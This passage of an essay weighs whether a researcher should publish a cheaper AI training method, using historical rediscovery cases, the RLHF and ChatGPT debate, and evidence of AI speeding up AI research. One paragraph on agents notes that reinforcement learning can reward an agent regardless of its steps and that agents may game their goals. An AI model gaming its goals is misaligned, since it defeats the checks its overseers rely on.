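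If coverage raised citations by 73%, it accounted for about 42% of the citations to the covered papers (0.73/1.73), and the rest would have come anyway. That is a smaller role for publicity than the "Nobody Cares" model suggests. But doctors already read the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and publicity can make much more difference to an obscure blog post or a gaming forum. Neither study shows how much sooner anyone used an idea. A scientist can add a citation in seconds, whereas trying a new training method on a large model means risking a great deal of computing time.

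### Sharing unfinished work

In the patent and Wikipedia studies, people shared finished work. People can also share ideas while they are still working on a problem, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, where each contestant starts from the last record. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a contest to test the effect of sharing work in progress. They randomly divided 733 programmers and scientists into three groups and gave them two weeks to write a fast, accurate program for labelling genetic sequences. In one group, participants could see all the code the others submitted. In another, nobody saw anyone else's code until the end. The third group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything.

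| | Secret until the end | Secret for one week | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Boudreau and Lakhani expected sharing to weaken people's motivation and narrow their search, and it did both. Fewer people took part when others could copy them, even though half the prize money in that group went to those whose code the winners had used. Participants reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14. Yet they reached a much better result with less than a third as many submissions, because they quickly focused on improving the most promising programs.

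There was only one group of each kind, so a single brilliant contestant could have changed the best score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that sharing will produce better results elsewhere. Their more general finding is the trade-off between improving a known approach and looking for another. If the researcher publishes early, other laboratories may build on her method faster but give up on different methods that would have turned out better.

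The contest also offers evidence on whether people use incomplete ideas. Of the 33 active contestants who could see one another's code, 30 looked at it, and they examined an average of 34 programs each, none of which was a finished solution. But borrowing was easy because everyone was working on the same problem, the website ranked the programs by score, and testing a change took almost no effort. Small experiments on training methods are somewhat like this, but training a frontier model isn't, and a laboratory can't be sure that what worked in a small experiment will still work at full scale.

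### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep such results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), which recounts this attempt, reports that he had already tried something similar in Britain, where scientists found the whole idea of secrecy alien and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

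That spring, Szilard's group proposed a voluntary agreement to stop publishing. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because one letter had already appeared in an American journal. In March 1939 his team published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many. Fermi's and Szilard's experiments at Columbia University had shown much the same thing, and their papers also came out in April.

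Others would have found this result within a few weeks anyway, so silence at Columbia alone would have achieved almost nothing. Within days of the April letter from Paris, the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive, and the French letter may have prompted him. But *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, found that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, so even an agreement that included Joliot would have had to hold back much more than two letters.

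A year later, in 1940, the Columbia team found that graphite would work in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. George Pegram, a senior physicist there, thought they should not publish their measurement, and this time they didn't. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, most likely because his samples were impure. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single factory in Norway.

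Bothe had the idea, the equipment and good reason to look, but he still got the wrong answer. If he had seen one published number, he would have known to check his graphite. A laboratory that had tried the researcher's training method and failed would likewise learn more from her result than from her explanation. If we only count rival groups, we miss cases like this, because we treat everyone who looks as equally likely to succeed.

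The secret's effect on the course of the war is less clear. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the army seems to have thought that purifying enough graphite would be too expensive. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares the bomb with advanced AI, notes that Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942. The graphite figure could therefore have saved Germany years of work on a reactor without leading to a bomb. But a cheap route to a reactor might also have made the full project look more attractive in 1942.

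Plutonium shows the same gap between having an idea and using it. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, which can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. Turner had realised that neutrons would turn this uranium into a new element that might. He held the letter back, but by July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had suggested much the same thing to the German army. Glenn Seaborg's team in California then made the element, plutonium, and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, the first in January 1941, according to APS News (2024). Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts that the details stayed out of print until after the war. Germany never produced plutonium for a bomb, because none of its reactors sustained a chain reaction.

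Besides the basic concepts, the atomic bomb required large amounts of uranium, several techniques for separating its different forms, a reactor design, pure graphite and a major political commitment (Ord, 2022). The United States spent about two billion dollars on it. Advanced AI is similarly limited by chips and electricity, so a rival with the idea may still be unable to use it. However, some ideas reduce the expense. Graphite made reactors cheaper, and the researcher's method would make training cheaper, so it is more valuable to a competitor than another insight into how a powerful model might work.

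Secrecy can also alert rivals to the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. If an AI company suddenly stopped publishing on one line of research, competitors could draw a similar conclusion, although the change would be less noticeable now that companies publish so little.

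### A codebreaking method found twice

Secret work on codes is a rare case where we know roughly how long rediscovery took. In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and governments used for decades. By 1974 its designers had found a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen way. Some differences between the two encrypted versions then appear more often than they would by chance, and these patterns reveal parts of the secret key.

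The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew the method. After talking to the agency, IBM strengthened DES against the attack and told nobody why. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

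Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, independently discovered the method and published it in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM discovered it and even longer after the NSA did. They noticed that DES resisted the attack strangely well and that small changes to its design made it much weaker, which suggested that its designers had known about the attack.

Sixteen years is only how long it took for somebody to publish the method. Other governments may have found it earlier and kept it secret, as the NSA did. The wait was also long because hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies studied ciphers in 1974. By the late 1980s, an active academic field had developed, so a rival was much more likely to find the idea. Far more people are looking for better training methods now than looked for attacks on ciphers in the 1970s, and AI systems are looking too.

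The design of DES had been public all along. Some critics studied the tables that protected it against the attack because they suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness there, but without knowing about the attack, they couldn't tell what the tables were for. A company that releases a trained model but not its training method is in a similar position, except that its rivals can run thousands of experiments to work out what it did.

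The method was also hard to use against DES, which had been designed to resist it. Even the improved attack that Biham and Shamir later described needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to recover a key. The method did much more damage to other ciphers, whose designers had not known about it. The effect of rediscovering an idea can therefore depend on who has prepared for it.

### Flaws in software

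Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. Governments that keep flaws secret have an interest in believing that nobody else will find them. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw, and one estimate was about three times the other.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 secret software flaws for which a private group had written working attacks. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15–20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

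If others have a constant 5.7% chance of finding a flaw each year, there is a 56% chance that none of them will find it within ten years. At 17.5% a year, that chance falls to 15%.

Both figures could be right for the flaws they describe. RAND's group had reason to collect flaws that would last, and public disclosures don't show whether a rival found one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted flaws in some of the most heavily searched software, where companies pay for reports. Their method also misses rediscoveries, since a second finder has little to report once the company has fixed the flaw. Someone with a secret AI idea needs to know which set of flaws it resembles. A cheaper way of training language models, which every developer wants, is more like the flaws Herr and colleagues counted, while an idea for a very different kind of AI is probably more like those in RAND's sample.

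These estimates describe searches done mostly by people, and AI could change the rate considerably. Suppose that five other groups each independently find 2% of the flaws in a program in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds a particular flaw is then about 10%. If better tools let each group find 10% of the flaws, that chance rises to 41%.

A jump in reported flaws is not enough to show that this has happened. The total could rise steeply without much overlap if AI is mostly finding flaws that people would have missed, in programs that nobody had checked. Or several groups might run the same model on the same program and get nearly the same list. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to repeat the 2017 count of duplicates on recent reports and separate the flaws that AI found from the rest.

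Rediscovery of software flaws may rise faster than rediscovery of training methods, because a computer can often check within minutes whether an attack works. A training method can look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out may cost millions of dollars. But a flaw loses most of its value once users install the fix, while a training method remains useful to every laboratory that learns of it until somebody finds a better one.

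## Does an idea that spreads sooner bring advanced AI sooner?

If the researcher publishes her method, rival laboratories can use it months earlier than they otherwise could. This brings advanced AI sooner only if the method speeds up the work that was holding those laboratories back. The fullest public argument about this kind of effect concerns a training method that alignment researchers helped develop at OpenAI, which later used it in ChatGPT.

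### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns from their choices to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

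Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought more ambitious ways of making AI safe would build on it. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued that this work had done little to speed up AI. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain somebody was to develop it. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

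Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had been an enormous success, and he thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to develop the method. Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano objected that if one added up the effects people claimed for ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and so on, the total would be far more than all the variation in AI investment. Habryka then guessed that total investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally, and that it could vary by half from year to year. He thought about half of that variation depended on which products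 took off. That would be $50–125 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would make up 8–20%.

Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, because it was only 2–5% of the total under that definition. He also noted that his own objection was flawed because some causes raise investment while others lower it. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would therefore typically move the total by only $100 billion ($10 billion × √100).

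Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Taking all effects into account, he thought withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building very powerful AI, which he guessed would make that money three to five times as effective as other AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

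These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which is a speed-up of at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano put the effect of his own contribution at a few days.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought a model trained on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, because the effect came from ChatGPT being easy to use and the public not knowing how good language models had become. OpenAI had released two similar models shortly before, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF, and the RLHF model was only modestly better in direct comparisons. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary tests don't measure how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a company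 protecting its reputation. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that Gwern guessed had been through no RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

The two also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out. If he was right, ChatGPT started the investment boom at most about 15 weeks early, and Habryka's estimate would require advanced AI to arrive sooner by most or all of that time. That seems too large a speedup, because building chip factories and training researchers also take time. Habryka's figure is easier to defend if GPT-4 would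 have impressed people much less without RLHF.

The estimate also depends on the size of the field. Another participant thought the major companies' AI investment in 2023 was closer to $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would then have been a 20% rise, and scaling up Christiano's own guess proportionally gives eight to ten weeks.

Christiano thought that others would have developed RLHF anyway. When a commenter argued that his work must then have been neutral, he replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

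### Do small gains grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticised Christiano on different grounds, arguing that small early gains would compound. A reply defending the essay gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If this compounds at 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion after ten years.

The extra sum grows to $12.4 billion, but if the rest of the field's investment also grows by 20% a year, the extra stays the same share of the total. In a field that starts with $100 billion, the discovery puts investment about 40 days ahead of schedule in both the first year and the tenth. This illustrates Shah's point that under exponential growth a lead doesn't lengthen with time. He also noted that the gain in the essay's graph was not small, since it equalled everything the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time left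 before catastrophe.

A lead lengthens only if the early gain raises the percentage rate at which the field improves. Investment might do this, if an impressive product prompts companies to increase their spending faster every year. If it only prompts them to start the same build-up earlier, the lead can't be longer than the head start. New recruits have a more lasting effect, because someone who joins the field a year early does an extra year of research and may train others. Competition can also speed up development, as each company spends more or tests less for fear of falling behind, though competing companies also duplicate one another's work.

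A more direct kind of feedback is AI that helps build better AI. In 2023 this was mostly a hypothesis, but people can now try to measure it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying it at Anthropic, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

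The factor of two could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

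If the doubling is real, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a factor of two to three for algorithms, and so four to nine for labour.

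Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace doubled. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for labour to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Evidence from code points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors were also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

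None of this proves that the growth sustains itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Still, the results are a reason to think that the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which put AI short of self-sustaining growth, was too low. Forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year.

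Feedback of this kind makes early publication matter more, because part of the head start becomes permanent. But better AI systems might also help a rival find the researcher's method for itself, which would shorten the head start. Developers with weaker models would get less of this help than Anthropic, so her post would save them more time.

### Overhang and payback

An early gain could also slow later progress. An *overhang* is capability that existing systems and hardware could support but that nobody has yet drawn out. Drawing it out now leaves less for later. *Payback* is the part of a speed-up that the field later loses because it has already taken the easy gains.

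Christiano's main example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* was agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. If companies spend billions of dollars on making language models larger but only millions on making agents work, a little more money for agents would improve AI a great deal. If nobody spends it now, companies will once agents become profitable, and AI will improve abruptly. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable.

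Payback can't be positive for every kind of progress. If everything in AI development happened one day earlier, advanced AI would arrive exactly one day earlier, so the average payback must be zero. Christiano expected payback to be positive in neglected areas, which can expand quickly when money arrives, and negative in areas that already get heavy investment, where a day gained now leads to a further gain later. He thought it was probably positive for all software and well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips.

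Christiano thought regaining half a day later was worthwhile because time is more valuable close to dangerous AI. Researchers can then study failures in systems much like the ones they fear, and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If a later day is worth two days now, losing one day now and regaining half a day later breaks even. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. People would have had longer to respond, and further growth would have been slower because developers would already have been doing large training runs. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful overall, but less harmful than it looked.

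*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objected that removing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Shah replied that Christiano had never denied this and was making a point about what happens afterwards. A commenter then asked when we can be sure that removing an overhang does no harm. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away, and pressing a button makes five years' worth of research happen at once, followed by a five-year halt. Advanced AI still arrives in ten years, and people have much longer to study the systems that come before it. Real discoveries, however, aren't followed by a halt. Impressive results attract money and lead to more ideas, and if removing the overhang was the last step needed, advanced AI arrives at once.

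There is little evidence either way. Preliminary work at AI Impacts found that a large advance left the later percentage rate of progress unchanged. That is evidence against payback as much as against compounding, because progress should have slowed after large advances if they had used up the easy gains.

Agents have since had the investment Christiano expected. By his rule, the benefit of improving them should have fallen from half a day towards zero, and may now be negative. Part of his case for agents has also weakened. He liked them because they worked in steps that people could read and check, and he expected them to become about as useful as people before they began seriously gaming their goals. But developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which can reward an agent for its result regardless of the steps it took.

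Overall progress shows no sign of the slowdown expected from payback. Epoch AI analysed its capabilities index and found that the best scores had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The speed-up began in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

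METR's time horizon provides a more specific test. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete half the time. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. This is an argument from overhang, because a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. There was no clear sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, though getting harder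 to measure.

Christiano could reply that progress would now be even faster if developers had neglected agents until 2026. Nobody can rule this out, since spending has also grown and AI now helps with the research. But any slowdown caused by starting on agents earlier has been too small to outweigh these two effects.

To offset today's speedup, the later slowdown also has to come before advanced AI does. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if that is several years too soon, little time remains for that slowdown to happen. The days lost by publishing now may also be the valuable late ones that Christiano wanted to save. If so, his reasons for worrying less in 2023 are now reasons to worry more.

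Any speedup from the researcher's method is unlikely to be offset by slower progress later. Christiano thought overhang mattered less for work on language model efficiency than for work on agents. Developers have been trying to cut training costs for years, so her method would add to an area that already gets a lot of attention.

### How much progress comes from ideas?

Publishing an idea can speed up AI only to the extent that progress comes from ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improved performance as much as a sevenfold increase in computing power would have. That was about a fifth of the gains from algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. But the paper concluded that growth in computing power had probably contributed more to recent gains than algorithms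 had.

The effects of better ideas and larger scale are hard to separate, because some ideas, including the transformer, help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports tests in which the older LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy standard, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, the choice between two common optimisers made about the same difference at every scale. If the researcher's method is an optimiser, its benefit may not grow with scale either.

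In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes describes how a common way of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. Suppose every developer had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models got larger, this method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms during years when nobody improved them.

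Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the correct choice of training settings, have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of that drop. The factors multiply, so the last column compares them on a logarithmic scale.

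| Where the saving came from | Factor | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

Byrnes wrote this quickly and says he has no experience of training language models, so the individual factors could easily be wrong. The comparison also leaves out growth in company spending, which matters most at the frontier. But if the breakdown is roughly right, cheaper hardware explains only about a quarter of the saving. The rest came from things people worked out, and a good deal of that could spread through publication. Data is a partial exception, because a rival can copy a better way of filtering web pages but not examples that another company has paid experts to write and kept private.

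Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a much higher estimate. He wrote in 2025 that the leading companies often find ideas that make training or running a model about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice as efficient, and occasionally ten times. He guessed that these added up to about a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes calculates that seven years at that rate would make models about 16,000 times as efficient, which he doesn't believe. He suspects that Amodei is counting some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, it may use them less efficiently at first, until its engineers restore the earlier efficiency. Amodei might count that as progress in algorithms, although it only lets the company get the full benefit of chips that have already been counted.

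This disagreement affects how rare the researcher's method would be. Byrnes's estimate of a tenfold gain since 2018 amounts to a little over three doublings, or one about every two and a half years. At that rate, a method that really halves the cost of training is a rare discovery, and the researcher's rivals are less likely to find an equivalent within a year. If Amodei's figures are right, the field gains as much every six months, and the leading companies may already have several ideas as good as hers.

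Even a rare discovery wouldn't put AI two and a half years ahead, because data and hardware also improve and spending grows in the meantime. Counting everything on Byrnes's list, the cost of matching GPT-2 halved about every nine months. By that measure, her method would put the field at most nine months ahead, and part or all of that lead would disappear by the time others would have found the method anyway.

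### Public knowledge and racing

ChatGPT also changed who was competing. Habryka worried that it had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. He thought they would be less careful than the companies already leading it and would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, and that a run of startling products would make the public more willing to support regulation. Christiano suggested that bringing more people into the field probably mattered more than the few weeks' difference in timing.

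Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a model of how knowledge affects an AI race. Developers choose how much safety to give up for better performance, and may or may not know how capable their rivals are. The result depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable developer wins. When luck matters most, developers gain so little from cutting corners on safety that none do, whatever they know about one another. As the race becomes more decisive, secrecy about capabilities is at first more dangerous than public knowledge of them, because developers may wrongly believe they are behind and take risks to catch up. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, because developers who know they are close in capability then have the most to gain from a small edge.

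AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead more decisive, because a company with slightly better models would also improve them faster. Public knowledge would then be most dangerous at about the time when a published idea has the most lasting effect on the pace of progress.

The model covers knowledge of how capable each developer is, but the researcher's post would also make some developers more capable. If her method helps those behind catch up with the leader, it could start the kind of close race in which developers are most tempted to cut corners. If the leader already has the method and the others are too far behind to catch up even with it, the post would change little about how they compete.

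## If the idea will come out anyway, should one publish or wait?

Steven Byrnes argues that a researcher loses little by withholding an idea that others will find anyway. If the idea is correct and developers need it to build advanced AI, somebody will publish it sooner or later, and any safety research that depends on it can start then. The same premise can also seem to favour publishing, because her silence won't keep the method from her rivals for long.

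Byrnes imagines knowing something important about how to build advanced AI, which a colleague could use to work out how to make such AI safer. He would rather the colleague did other useful safety work until an AI researcher published the same idea. If a company finds the idea first and keeps it secret, its own safety team can do the work, and will have more time because competitors don't have the idea. If Byrnes is wrong about how advanced AI works, nobody has lost anything by not hearing his theory.

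Waiting does more harm if the safety work is slow. Byrnes himself makes this point against people who want to leave most safety research until advanced AI is close. Some of that research takes years however many people work on it, because it takes a long time to develop concepts, test tools and persuade sceptics. If the colleague's project would take three years, and the idea it depends on comes out one year before advanced AI does, the project would finish two years too late.

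The publication may also never come. In the earlier model, if five groups each have a one in five chance of publishing what they find, there is a 33% chance that none of them will, even if they all find the idea. Safety researchers outside the companies would then be waiting for a publication that never comes. A company's own safety team could still use the idea, but only if the company uses its lead to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

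Byrnes publishes some ideas and withholds others, and says he never finds out whether he chose correctly. The researcher's method is an easy case for him because hardly any safety work depends on knowing how to train models cheaply. Safety researchers would gain mainly by being able to train more models on small budgets.

### Harms and benefits shrink together

Let *b* be the good that publication does for each month that others have the idea early, and let *c* be the harm. If the head start is *h* months, the net effect is

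*h*(*b* − *c*)

A shorter head start makes the net effect of publishing smaller but can't change whether it is good or bad. If publishing the method two years early would do more harm than good, so would publishing it two weeks early, though the harm would be much smaller. A researcher who expects others to find the idea soon therefore still has to judge whether having it early does more good or harm before she can decide whether to publish or wait.

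The discount differs between harm and good if the people who would use the idea badly would otherwise wait a different length of time for it than the people who would use it well. Suppose rival laboratories would find an idea in 5 months, and each month they have it early does three units of harm. Each month that university safety researchers have it early does one unit of good. If the safety researchers would also have had it in 5 months, publishing does 15 units of harm and 5 of good. But if the laboratories would have kept the idea secret, and the safety researchers would have waited 20 months to read about it, the harm is still 15 units but the good rises to 20. An idea that companies will soon find and hide is therefore a better candidate for publication than one they will soon publish. This helps the researcher's case less than it might seem to, because the long wait for her method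 would apply to weaker AI developers who could use it to join the race, as well as to students and small companies.

Some effects don't depend on the head start at all. Readers may spot a mistake in the method, or tell the researcher that somebody tried it years ago. She gets the credit, although this mostly takes credit away from whoever would have published next. Her post might also encourage other laboratories to publish ideas that nobody else would have found. If these fixed effects come to *f* in total, the net effect of publishing is

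*h*(*b* − *c*) + *f*

Rediscovery can now change the answer, because when the head start *h* is very small, *f* is almost the only effect of publishing that remains. Suppose the harm exceeds the good by two units a month and *f* is worth one unit. Publishing does more good than harm only if the head start is shorter than half a month. For it to be that short, each of the five rivals would have to be able to find the method alone in about two and a half months, even if they all published whatever they found. So "others would find it anyway" can justify publishing a mildly harmful idea, but only if others are very close to it and publishing has some benefit that doesn't shrink with the head start.

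### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People used this argument long before they worried about AI. In a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that the same excuse would cover almost any crime, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer.

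Still, Glover takes the argument seriously, because he thinks the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021), a summary of the paper for an ethics course, he accepts that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people often overlook side effects. The weapons scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, while his replacement might not have looked for such research if the job had been taken. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate in science, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that these effects won't always be decisive. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might have a good case for taking the job.

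The researcher's decision could affect how much her rivals publish, as well as when they get her method. People often underestimate this side effect, which could work like what Glover calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and still fewer people buy it. Similarly, each laboratory that stops publishing could give the others less to read and more reason to protect what they have, while each one that publishes could make secrecy look less normal. If the researcher is well known, her influence on them could matter more than the head start.

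Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Glover rejects a similar test, "what if everyone did that?", using an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. Applying the test properly means describing the act with every feature that affects its consequences, so the scientist would have to ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*. The answer is then the same as if he had asked only about his own act. The test can give a different answer if one ignores what other people will do, but that can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

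#### Adding up small effects

Even if each researcher is right that one publication makes little difference, many researchers reasoning this way could together speed up AI considerably. The usual reply is that each is responsible only for their own share, but whether that is a good reply depends on how the effects of their publications combine.

In the simplest case, small speed-ups add up. If 300 researchers each publish an idea that brings advanced AI forward by one day, together they bring it forward by about ten months. Glover gives a similar example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans. The first time, each bandit takes a whole plate. The next week, each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can taste the difference that one bean makes, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover's words, quoted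 in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). But the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which is as bad as stealing one person's lunch.

In such cases each researcher need only count their own share, as long as they don't round it down to zero. If a day's speed-up does more harm than the publication does good, each of the 300 has enough reason not to publish. Small chances of a large effect should also be counted, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). If there is a 1% chance that a researcher's method is the last thing needed for advanced AI, and publishing it would then bring advanced AI forward by 4.8 months, the expected speed-up is about a day and a half.

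The argument that an idea will come out anyway fails when several people could each cause the same harm. Suppose three laboratories have a method that nobody else would find for two years, and each publishes it now because it expects the other two to publish it next month. Each correctly calculates that it brings the method forward by a month at most, but together they bring it forward by two years. Their separate effects add up to three months at most, which leaves at least 21 months of the speed-up unaccounted for.

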